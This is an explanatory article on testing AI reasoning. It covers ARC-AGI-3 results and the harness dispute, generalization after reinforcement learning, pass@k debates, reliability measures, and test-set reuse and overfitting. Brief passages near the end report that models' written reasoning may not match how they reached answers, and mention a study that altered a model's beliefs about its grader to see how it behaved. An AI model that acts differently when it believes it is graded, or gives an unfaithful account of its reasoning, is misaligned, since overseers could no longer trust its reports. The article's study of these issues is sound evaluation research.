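The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, and the lower figure for Fable 5.2, from results that the Foundation released on December 4. Fable 5.2's higher figure, 97.7%, comes from ARC Prize's *Results* list, which omits the harness. It almost certainly belongs in the last column, because the score listed there for Gemini 4 Argon is its adapter score.

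Comparing 7.8% with 99.9% would therefore combine the effects of a new model and a new harness. Under the standard harness, the best OpenAI score still rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September.

With the adapter and at its highest reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. That run scored 98.6%, slightly below the model's best, because the cap gives little credit for beating people by a wide margin.

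The Foundation now finds that leading models tend either to fail to work out how a game works or, once they do, to play it about as efficiently as people. Before the launch, it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people, even on games the systems could solve.

The human testers had 90 minutes for a session and earned a bonus for each game they solved, so it made sense for them to press a button and see what happened instead of thinking for five minutes first. A model isn't penalised for the time it spends reasoning before it acts. Some of the difference in action counts may come from these different incentives rather than from faster learning.

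The prize competition has stricter rules. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Competition*, entrants have no internet access, so they cannot call the large commercial models, and winners must publish their code. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won again in 2026, with 72.56%. No one has yet claimed the $700,000 prize for a score of 100%. According to ARC Prize, by June Tufa Labs had switched from predicting screen changes to using a small open language model that plays by writing and running Python code.

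*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on a single graphics card. Its agents test guesses about a game's rules with short sequences of actions, then write the confirmed rules and rejected guesses to files they can consult after the model's working memory has filled up. With these notes, an open model scored about 13 points higher than GPT-6 Astra did under the standard harness, though not necessarily on the same games.

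### The dispute over the harness

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, but it scored 7.8% on these puzzle games. Two weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. OpenAI examined its model's attempts and blamed the low score on two features of the harness.

A reasoning model writes private text before its visible reply. The standard harness kept the replies but discarded the private text after every move. At each turn the model could see its earlier moves and any brief notes in its replies, but not the plan behind those moves, so it had to work out the game again.

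The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so the history could hold at most about 42 screens. The sixth level of one public game takes people about 50 actions, so the harness could drop the start of the level before a model reached the end.

OpenAI changed both settings, letting the model keep its private reasoning and replacing the cut-off with compaction, which summarises the model's earlier work when the conversation gets too long. On the public games the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. These figures are not comparable with the 7.8%, which came from the harder hidden games. OpenAI argues that it trains its models to work with these settings and uses them in its products, so a test without them measures the model under conditions its users rarely encounter.

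The scoring formula magnifies the effect of forgetting. An agent that forgets earlier results repeats experiments, and taking twice as many actions cuts its score for a level to a quarter. If it gets stuck, it also misses the later levels, which carry the most weight.

GPT-6 Astra's results with different amounts of reasoning are a further hint that memory is the bottleneck. With the adapter, the model scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at all six settings. Under the standard harness, it scored 62.7% at the highest setting and 17.5% at the "low" setting, but 35.2% with private reasoning switched off. One possible explanation is that without private reasoning, the model reasons in its visible reply, which the harness keeps.

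The Foundation used a common, bare interface so that it could compare companies' models under the same conditions. The interface contains all the information needed to solve each game, and the model only has to decide what to write down. The Foundation believes that a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) should manage this without special help. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

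It also worried that a harness could include its designers' understanding of the games. Researchers at Duke University built a harness while working with a small number of public games. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game when using it, but scored 0% on another game with or without it. The first result shows that the model could read the screens and send moves, while the second shows that help designed around some games may be useless on others.

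Zeng, Wang and colleagues went further in July in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes a model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what happened, and use the program to plan. Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 together reached 99% on the public games, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 95%. The rule for combining runs inflates these scores somewhat, because any game with a score below 80 got a second run with a stronger model or setting, and the higher score counted.

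Chollet considers it fair to use general settings that a company offers to all its customers, but not harnesses made for the benchmark. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* described this as a concession that the original score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. The Foundation now publishes results from both harnesses.

The adapter score is better for comparing models with people, because the human testers remembered their own reasoning from one move to the next and would have done badly if they had forgotten it each time. The standard score is better for comparing models under equal conditions, but it partly measures how well a model writes notes to itself. The choice of score can reverse a ranking. Fable 5.2 is 11 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra on the standard score and about 2 points behind it on the adapter score.

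### What a near-perfect score establishes

A score near 100% on the hidden games is strong evidence that a model can explore an unfamiliar game, infer its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. The model cannot have memorised button sequences for games it has never seen. Random play rarely gets past the first levels, and systematic trial and error would use far too many actions. The simple shortcuts that explained earlier successes, such as running right or following a wall, would not work across 55 games with different mechanics.

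GPT-6 Astra's notes provide some evidence about how it plays. In one game it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms, the position of each mechanism's control, and an ordered plan for extending one and retracting others. This fits the working definition of reasoning, in which an agent derives a plan from relations it represents. However, a note may not have determined the next move, and ARC Prize picked these examples because they stood out.

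The evidence is more direct when the model can write and run code. In a separate test with such tools, GPT-6 Astra played a maze game with guards. It first wrote a program to find routes, then added programs for combat and the guards' patrols, and used another to check its predictions against the screen. A reader can inspect these programs to see how the model represented the game and planned its moves. The human testers had no such tools, so comparing the model's performance with theirs would not be fair.

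The Foundation's games are deterministic, with fixed rules and a definite end, and the Foundation says they do not represent the complexity of the real world. A player can always assume that a solution exists and that the game won't change until they act, but someone running a business or choosing a research question can't assume either.

Mike Knoop, the Foundation's other co-founder, wrote, "We lack evidence to call this AGI yet," as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. The Foundation had said at the launch that even a perfect score would not prove general intelligence. It hopes to release its next test, ARC-AGI-4, in early 2027, with tasks that require inventing new ideas.

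### Could training on similar games explain the rise?

A company could prepare a model for ARC-AGI-3 without seeing the hidden games. It could have a model write thousands of games in the same format, let it play them, and reward it for winning. The model might then recognise a hidden game's mechanics as a variation on something it had practised. The Foundation anticipated this and tries to leave specially prepared systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect how companies train their models.

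It believes that something similar happened with the earlier puzzles, whether by design or by accident. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 on grids of numbers, without mentioning ARC-AGI or colours, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as in ARC-AGI's colour code. The model had evidently been trained on a good deal of ARC-AGI data, but this test doesn't measure how much that data raised its score.

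There is no comparable evidence about GPT-6 Astra. ARC Prize's report does not discuss the model's training, and the circumstantial evidence is mixed.

The harness experiments suggest that much of the rise did not require special training. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings, and Zeng and colleagues raised the same model's score to 95% without changing its weights. Models available in July could therefore already work out many of these games when given better ways to remember and plan. This argument is weaker for the hidden games, which are harder and which harness designers could not study.

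The score under the standard harness rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. Better memory settings cannot explain this rise, so the model itself must have changed. It may have become better at reasoning in general or at writing notes, or it may have been trained on similar games. Each of these would raise the score in the same way, so the cause cannot be identified from the score alone. Models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all passed 97% between September and November, but this does not settle the question, because the companies could have made the same general advances or all trained their models on similar games.

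A better check would be to have another studio build new games in a different format and confirm with human testers that they are no harder. A model that had learned to handle unfamiliar games should do about as well on them as on ARC-AGI-3, while one that relied on practice with ARC-AGI-3 lookalikes should do much worse.

ARC-AGI-3's scoring formula covers only part of Chollet's ratio. It counts the experience an agent gains inside the test game but not the practice it had beforehand. Suppose one model needs 20 actions to master a game after training on a million similar ones, and another needs 20 without having played anything like it. Both get the same score, but by Chollet's definition the second is far more intelligent. People also arrive with years of experience, some of it from video games, and the designers could only limit that advantage by leaving out familiar symbols and game mechanics.

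## Testing language models trained by reinforcement learning

Earlier practice is hard to account for in most tests of language models, including ARC-AGI-3, because a model has read an enormous amount of text before its reinforcement learning begins.

### Training with verifiable rewards

Developers first train a model to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. Researchers call the result the base model. Many developers then show it examples of good answers, which is ordinary supervised learning, and add reinforcement learning last. For mathematics and programming they mostly use verifiable rewards, which a program gives when it confirms that an answer is correct. The training repeats four steps:

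1. The developer picks a problem whose answer a program can check, such as an equation or a programming task with tests.
2. The model writes several attempts, each consisting of some reasoning and a final answer.
3. The program gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The training algorithm makes the words in the better attempts more probable and the words in the worse attempts less probable.

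In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, "better" means better than the model's other attempts at the same problem. The strength of the adjustment for attempt i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s},$$

where r<sub>i</sub> is its reward, and r̄ and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every word in an attempt gets the same value, so a mistaken step in an attempt that ends well gets as much credit as a sound one. If all 16 attempts fail, none is better than average and the model learns nothing from the problem.

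When a language model is trained by reinforcement learning, each problem corresponds to a level in a game, each word the model writes is an action, and the episode ends when the model gives its final answer.

### What "held out" means for a language model

Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to train a language model on 50,000 mathematics problems and keeps another 1,000 for testing. The reinforcement learning leaves out those 1,000, but the base model's pretraining data may have included them, along with their solutions, from a website. This cannot happen with a CoinRun agent trained from random weights, because it has no pretraining.

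Testing the base model on the same 1,000 problems helps, because the difference between the two scores shows how much the later training improved performance. It doesn't show whether that training taught the model to solve such problems or only to recall more reliably the solutions it had read. Invented tasks avoid most of this uncertainty, because their answers are unlikely to be in any model's training text.

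The tester also has to choose how much the test problems should differ from the training problems. The most similar test uses new problems of the same type. Harder problems, new types of problem and other domains are progressively less similar, and a model that does well at one level can fail at the next.

### Running functions backwards

In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) built such a ladder of tests from invented puzzles. The model sees an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and has to find two different inputs that produce that output. One function replaces each digit with the difference between it and the next digit, and the last digit with the difference between it and the first. The inputs 20, 31 and 42 all produce the output 22.

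Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, was trained on 50,000 puzzles made from 18 functions, with six other functions held out. It scored about 91% to 92% on the held-out functions, and still scored above 80% when the puzzles asked for three to six inputs instead of two. Outputs of 6 to 10 digits instead of 4 to 6 were harder, especially when the puzzles also asked for more inputs. The model scored 6% on functions whose output is longer or shorter than the input, which was never the case in training.

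The first result is less impressive than it looks, because Pang and Wang deliberately made the six held-out functions similar to the training functions. The 91% score on these functions did not predict the 6% result.

The model's written reasoning partly explains the failure. On the held-out functions, it usually worked backwards from the output, deducing most digits from equations, which Pang and Wang call derivation. A second language model classified the written solutions and found derivation in 85% of those for the held-out functions and 48% of those for the length-changing functions. In the rest of the length-changing solutions, the tested model guessed whole strings and checked them one at a time, often until it ran out of space. The switch to guessing can't fully explain the failure, because a score of 6% on these functions means that most of the model's derivations were also wrong.

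A second model trained on an equal mixture of the original puzzles and puzzles with exactly one solution, such as "reverse the digits and add 1 to each". The single-solution puzzles are less like the test, which asks for several solutions, yet the second model used derivation in 92% of its attempts at the length-changing functions and scored 25%. Over three training runs, the average scores were 5.3% with the original training and 21.7% with the mixture. The two models had scored about the same on the held-out functions, so an ordinary held-out test would not have revealed this difference.

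The researchers also tested both models in another domain, using six mathematics benchmarks. The average score was 35.1% before this training, 35.9% after training on the original puzzles and 39.8% after training on the mixture. Some of these benchmarks are very small. On the AIME 2024 competition, the mixture's improvement from 10.0% to 13.3% is one extra problem out of 30.

Pang and Wang chose their model because the puzzles were difficult for it but learnable. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached only 27.1% on the basic task after training, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct reached 97.8% almost at once, so they used neither. The study therefore shows that a model can stop using a sound method outside its training conditions, but not how often other models do so.

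### From household chores to web shopping

Agents can be tested across domains in the same way. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text-based world at a time and tested it in others. In ALFWorld, the agent does household chores with commands such as "open fridge". In WebShop, it searches an online shop for a product that fits a customer's request. One version of the agent wrote out its reasoning before each action, while another gave only the action.

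The table shows success rates after training in ALFWorld, from two different starting models.

| Starting model | ALFWorld: with reasoning | Without | WebShop: before training | With reasoning | Without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No supervised warm-up | 73.0% | 77.0% | 34.4% | 15.2% | 0.8% |
| Supervised warm-up | 82.5% | 73.2% | 38.3% | 30.5% | 1.0% |

In the first row, the agent without reasoning did better at household tasks but had almost entirely lost the ability to shop. A developer who looked only at household tasks would have picked that agent. In the second row, reasoning helped with both kinds of task, and the shopping score was 30.5% with reasoning and 1.0% without it.

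However, these agents had already been exposed to web shopping. The first starting model had received 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop, and the second had seen recorded WebShop attempts during its supervised warm-up. All four agents then got worse at web shopping. The experiment measures how much of an existing skill survives training on something else, which is the "tax" of the title. It provides little evidence about whether agents can learn to shop by doing chores.

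Reasoning did not always help, either. After training in WebShop from the first starting model, the agent without reasoning solved 17.8% of puzzles in the box-pushing game Sokoban, against 12.8% for the agent with reasoning, and did only slightly worse than that agent at chores. The paper's summary figures also warrant caution, because they include relative falls of more than 200%, and a success rate cannot fall by more than 100%.

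The choice of training world also affected performance in other worlds. Agents trained on Sokoban from the second starting model kept a success rate of 34.0% in WebShop, although pushing boxes is unrelated to shopping. Adding irrelevant details, such as the colour of a wall, to the household descriptions raised the first model's WebShop score after training from 15.2% to 23.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that training preserves other skills better in worlds that have more information to sift and require longer plans. This is a reasonable guess, but four worlds are too few to establish it.

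Some agents learn by writing notes for themselves while the network stays fixed, and they show a similar pattern. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, found that notes on failed attempts helped agents repair their failures on the same tasks but rarely helped on unseen ones. Even when the researchers kept only the notes they had checked and found correct, agents in four of five set-ups did no better on unseen tasks than with no notes.

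### A guarantee from the training problems

A training score normally doesn't guarantee performance on new problems, because the model may have memorised the answers. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, address this by limiting how much training can change the model. If the whole change fits into a very small file, it cannot hold thousands of memorised answers.

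Suppose that the change takes C bits to write down, and that the model makes n attempts at each of m training problems, with rewards between 0 and 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − d,

$$\text{true mean} \ge \text{training mean} - \left(1+\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)\sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/d)}{2m}}.$$

This is Hoeffding's formula with an added term for the size of the change. With 456,285 problems (the size of the paper's mathematics collection), 64 attempts at each and d = 0.05, the margin is about 6 percentage points for a change of 4,000 bits. It is more than 300 points for a change of 10 million bits, so the formula guarantees nothing for a change of that size.

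Ordinary training changes too much of a model to give a useful guarantee of its accuracy, so Zhu and colleagues trained a teacher in the usual way, trained a student with very few trainable parameters to imitate it, and then rounded those parameters. The students kept 84% to 97% of their teachers' accuracy. In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's. Memorising the training problems therefore cannot account for all of the improvement.

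Like Hoeffding's formula, the guarantee requires i.i.d. problems and covers only new problems from the same source. It applies to the compressed student, not the teacher. Strictly, the base model must also have been fixed independently of the training problems. If its pretraining data included them, as it may have with public collections, the training score could be too high for reasons the formula does not account for.

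A developer who can set aside ten thousand fresh problems can do better with an ordinary test set, which gives a margin of 1.4 points and requires no compression. Neither method protects against a change of task, such as the switch to length-changing functions.

### More ability, or the same ability used more reliably?

Even a real improvement on new problems leaves a question about its origin. The training may have given the model an ability it lacked, or it may have made the model use an ability it already had more often. Researchers study this by giving a model many attempts. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

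$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k.$$

The tester averages this over all the problems. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained on verifiable rewards. The trained versions scored higher when k was small, but the base models overtook them as k rose into the tens or hundreds. On one benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128.

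An invented example with two problems shows how this can happen.

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 2% | 6% | 99.7% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The training has made the model far more useful for anyone who wants a single answer. But it has also narrowed the model to one kind of solution, and the model no longer solves problem B.

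A model given hundreds of attempts can get the right number by luck, so Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand for school mathematics problems that a model got right less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved 25 of these problems, and for 24 it had written at least one sound solution. Results are similar in programming, where a lucky guess would have to pass every test. They conclude that this kind of training makes models better at finding solutions the base model could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems they can solve.

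How much this proves depends on what counts as being able to solve a problem. As Yue and colleagues acknowledge, even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, so "can solve" is only meaningful for a stated number of attempts. One correct answer in 256 is useful to someone with a program that checks answers, but anyone without one has no way to tell it from the 255 wrong answers. For them, a model's ability is mostly a matter of how reliably it answers correctly.

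Later work disputes the result itself. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks problems that a base model failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, including problems from a held-out benchmark, though losses on other problems increasingly offset these gains. Some of the gains are bound to be luck. A model with a 1-in-500 chance of solving a problem will fail 256 times in a row about 60% of the time, and then has a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in the next 256 attempts. But the paper also reports that training only on problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, which is harder to attribute to luck.

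*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, cites a project called ProRL. Prolonged training in that project kept extending what a model could solve on some difficult programming and unfamiliar tasks, but the gains levelled off on others. The survey suggests that studies often disagree because their base models differ in how well they already suit the task.

The same data can also support opposite conclusions. In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) tracked a one-billion-parameter model during training on school mathematics. Its pass@1 rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. Bangera and Gupta argue that the model had the knowledge from the start. That is fair for the 94.5% of problems it could already solve within 256 attempts, but by the measure Yue and colleagues use, the model could solve more problems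 after training.

Small test sets are another problem. *What Broke & Why* states that reinforcement learning does not expand ability, citing a model whose pass@1 rose by 2.1 points while its pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems solved out of 30, so the fall may amount to a single problem. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) says that most studies report pass@k curves without properly testing whether they cross, and it provides a test. It treats a crossing as a sign that training has shifted success from some problems to others, which doesn't imply a fixed limit on ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) recommends listing the problems that the base model solved and the trained model lost, since an average can hide them.

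The answer also varies by task for agents. In *Rollout-Time Intervention*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained an agent with eight billion parameters and averaged its results over one to four attempts. On 20 hard tasks, only reliability improved, as the share that the agent solved at least once stayed at about 24% while the share that it solved every time rose from 15.9% to 20.8%. On navigation tasks, both figures rose by more than 11 points.

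Chen and colleagues also tried to teach the agent tasks it could not solve. When all its attempts at a task failed, they gave a copy of the model the grading criteria, had it correct the decisive mistake, and trained the agent on the corrected attempt. They report that the agent then solved tasks it originally could not. This is compatible with Yue and colleagues' finding, because the grading criteria add information that is not available in ordinary training.

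Ordinary training on small open models seems mainly to make their existing abilities more reliable, though under favourable conditions it also seems to expand what they can do somewhat. The largest model that Yue and colleagues compared in mathematics had 32 billion parameters, so it would be rash to apply this conclusion to the leading commercial models.

### Being right every time

If the training mostly adds reliability, it makes sense to measure reliability directly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) does this with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions are grouped into 136 families of four. Questions in the same family need the same skill but differ in details such as names or layout. A model attempts each question four times and gets credit for a family only if all 16 answers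 are correct.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single attempt, and averaged 86% on the stricter whole-family measure. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, with 97.8% on single attempts and 92.4% on whole families. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 91.2% on single attempts, less than 7 points lower, but 63.0% on whole families, 29 points lower. A few of its failures were refusals rather than mistakes.

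A single wrong answer out of 16 fails the whole family, so some drop in score is inevitable. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes were spread randomly across all questions and attempts, it would get about 70% of families right. Its actual score is much higher because it repeatedly fails the same few questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never got right and half from questions that it got right only sometimes.

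The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these numbers are not error rates for everyday use. The comparison with people also needs care, because no person was tested on answering correctly 16 times in a row. Individuals answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, below the best models' single-attempt scores, and all four people who tried a question got it right in only 86 of the 136 cases. An occasional mistake is therefore poor evidence that a model cannot reason, just as it would be for a person.

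About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading a picture. In another 8%, the model missed a changed detail and answered the well-known version of the question, as one would expect if it were relying on recall. For example, it gave the textbook answer to an altered riddle.

### Written reasoning as evidence

A model's written steps could help it reach an answer without being a complete or accurate record of how it did so, even though they look like one. The claim that the steps help the model and the claim that they accurately record how it reached its answer therefore need separate evidence.

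There is good evidence that the reasoning steps are useful. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the reasoning effort of Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, its strict score on mathematical and symbolic tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%. On visual tasks it fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%.

Reasoning steps might improve a model's answers only because longer text gives it more computation. Prasad, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality*, using supervised training on school word problems. A model that learned to give only the answer scored 14.9%. It scored 16.5% with meaningless filler before the answer and 59.0% with a one- or two-sentence explanation. Inserting eight irrelevant steps into the explanations lowered the score to 23.0%. The ranking was the same on problems altered to include larger numbers or distracting sentences. The content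 of the steps therefore matters, at least for this model.

The evidence that the steps are a full record is much weaker. Pang and Wang looked at their first model's internal activity just before it began to reason. A simple classifier using only this activity could predict better than chance whether the model would derive its answer or guess, even after they allowed for differences between functions and tests. Something had therefore already influenced the model's choice of method before it wrote anything about the function. For the model trained on the mixture, the predictions became reliable only after the model had written its analysis, which suggests that its choice depended more on the problem.

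A model's final answer also doesn't always match its written reasoning. Kelly and colleagues examined 132 failures on simple text procedures, most of them by small models. In 42, the model worked out the correct result and then wrote a different answer. Models can also reach correct answers through unsound reasoning. Yue and colleagues looked at six very hard competition problems that a trained model had answered correctly, and found a correct answer backed by sound reasoning for only four of them. Training doesn't directly discourage unsound reasoning that leads to a correct answer, because the reward depends on the final answer.

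A more direct check is to change a number halfway through the reasoning and let the model continue. If the answer changes to match, the answer depends on that step. If it doesn't, the model may have detected the error or may never have relied on the step. Testers can also avoid relying on the model's account of its reasoning. Højmark and colleagues did this by changing what a model believed about its grader and observing what it did.

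### Problems that nobody had solved

An open problem has an advantage as a test item because the model's training text cannot have contained a solution if nobody had yet found one.

In October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions to or progress on 372 mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt. About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog on computer-checked mathematics. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, which shows why such code is valuable. A checker confirms only that the proof establishes the statement in the code, so a mathematician still has to make sure that this statement expresses the problem.

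A few of the problems may have had forgotten solutions in old papers, but that cannot plausibly explain hundreds of results. Nor can guessing, since a long proof fails if one step does not follow. Even if the model recombined techniques it had read about, as human mathematicians do, choosing techniques and fitting them together so that every step follows is a way of deriving a conclusion from the relations in the problem. These results are therefore strong evidence of reasoning in mathematics, by the working definition used here. Kelly and colleagues mention other examples, including AI-assisted, computer-checked work on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and on the generalised Riemann hypothesis.

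The results do not show whether reinforcement learning created the ability. Testing that would require giving the base model the same problems and a great many attempts. The results also do not show that the model is reliable. It made progress on about 9% of the problems, which is weak evidence of how it would do on others unless we know how OpenAI chose these.

Mathematics is also unusually well suited to reinforcement learning. The problem statement contains all the relevant information, a failed attempt uses only computation, and a program can often confirm success. A doctor choosing a treatment has incomplete information, may get only one attempt, and may never learn whether another choice would have been better. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* reports that the reasoning that models learn from verifiable rewards helps much less with general question answering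 than with problems whose answers can be checked. Tests of how far mathematical reasoning carries over to fields like medicine have to use tasks from those fields, including changed tasks as well as new ones.

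## How test sets lose their value

A held-out task is only a fair test while it is new to both the model and the people building it. Suppose a developer keeps each change that raises the test score. The model has not trained on any test item, but the test scores have influenced which changes it includes. After hundreds of such decisions, the model may do better on that test set than on other tasks from the same source. Researchers call this repeated use of a test set adaptive reuse.

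### How guessing can look like skill

Suppose 1,000 programs answer a test of 100 yes-or-no questions by tossing coins. Each program gets about 50 right on average, but the best of the thousand will typically get about 66. A single program chosen in advance would have less than one chance in a thousand of doing that well, so anyone who saw only the winner's score would think it was skilled. On 100 new questions, the winner would get about 50 right.

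Hoeffding's formula works in this case if the tester counts all 1,000 programs. The margin that covers them all at once is 23 points, and the winner's score is only 16 points above its true mean.

The formula fails when the developer uses the scores to build something new. Suppose the developer reverses all the answers of every program that scored below 50, which raises the average score to about 54. The developer then takes a majority vote of all 1,000 programs on each question. The vote gets about 99 of the 100 questions right, though it would get only half of any new questions right. The developer has recovered nearly all the correct answers from the 1,000 scores, without ever seeing the answers themselves.

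Few developers would do this deliberately, but ordinary data analysis can have a similar effect. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples and 10,000 held-out examples. Each example consisted of 10,000 random numbers and a random label, so no classifier could do better than 50% except by chance. The analyst looked for numbers that correlated with the label in both sets, then combined the 500 with the strongest correlations in the training set into a classifier. It scored over 63% on the held-out examples. The margin of error for a classifier fixed in advance would have been 1.4 points.

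Their remedy, Thresholdout, is a program that stands between the analyst and the held-out examples:

1. The analyst submits a model, and the program computes its scores on the training and held-out examples.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold (about 4 points in the experiment), the program returns the training score. The analyst learns only that the two scores are close.
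3. If they differ by more, the program returns the held-out score with some random noise added, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

Each answer reveals very little about any one held-out example, so later models can hardly adapt to the held-out set. In the simulation, Thresholdout kept the reported accuracy close to the true 50%. When 20 of the 10,000 numbers carried a faint signal, the analyst could still find a good classifier. The mathematical guarantee requires more cautious settings than the experiment used.

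*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) proposes a simpler rule for competitions. The leaderboard shows a team a new score only if it beats the team's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old score. Under this rule, the developer with 1,000 coin-tossing programs would see the score change only a few times, and could not tell which of the other programs had scored above 50.

Reusing a test set seems to do less damage in practice than these examples suggest. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine-learning competitions, shows scores on one part of the test data during a competition and uses another part for the final ranking. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared results on the two parts in over 100 competitions and found little evidence of substantial overfitting.

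### Rebuilding the ImageNet test

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that had been a standard benchmark for almost ten years. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. On the 10,000 new images, the accuracy of the model that had led on the original test set fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and that of AlexNet, a much older network, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The ranking barely changed, with the former leader coming third and AlexNet staying in 64th place.

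Matthew Crosby, who set out the five requirements for a test of thinking, took the drop as a sign of overfitting to ImageNet. Recht and colleagues disagree. They found that each additional point of accuracy on the old test went with about 1.1 additional points on the new one, so the more accurate models lost less. If years of tuning had inflated the scores, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most tuning.

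"Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?" suggests that its new test images were slightly harder than the originals. It compares three versions of the new test, which differ in how often workers had picked each image as an example of its label. When workers had picked the images 73% of the time on average, accuracy was about 12 points lower than on the original test. At 85% it was 3 points lower, and at 93% it was 2 points higher. A seemingly minor choice of which correctly labelled images to include could therefore shift accuracy by about 14 points.

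This does not explain why the new images were harder. Workers picked the original images 71% of the time, and the version with the 12-point drop came closest to that rate.

Recht and colleagues also acknowledge that they cannot rule out every kind of overfitting. Reuse might have raised all the models' scores by about the same amount, which would leave the ranking intact. Checking this would require a second test set, split off at random when the benchmark was made and then hidden for years, and they knew of none. But their evidence counts against the more worrying possibility that years of work had improved results only on the original test. That test ranked models reliably, but it was a poor guide to their accuracy on even very similar photographs.

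### Tuning an algorithm to its benchmark

In reinforcement learning, training every agent from scratch does not prevent this kind of reuse. The new network starts with random weights, but researchers may have chosen its size, learning rate and way of representing the game because they did well in earlier experiments on the same benchmark.

In *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (2011), Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues called this problem "environment overfitting". Mountain Car, for example, is a standard exercise in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. In the extreme case, an "algorithm" that contains the best policy from the start will beat any algorithm that has to learn it. Whiteson and colleagues considered the problem worse than in supervised learning, because developers can run a public simulator as often as they like,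 until they know almost everything about the test. In *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Patterson, Neumann and colleagues point to studies showing that popular algorithms are sensitive to their settings, so small choices can matter a great deal.

Some of the benefit of tuning is luck. If scores vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points, and a developer tries 20 equally good settings once each, the highest score will be about 9 points above the average. Rerunning the top-scoring setting with new random seeds will reveal this luck, but not whether the setting suits only this game.

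Whiteson and colleagues recommend declaring a family of environments and testing on a random sample from it. In one such family, the agent must keep a helicopter hovering in wind whose speed changes from trial to trial. Developers can practise on as many samples as they like, since the evaluator will draw new ones. An agent that specialises in the declared family is not overfitting, because the family defines what the agent is supposed to handle.

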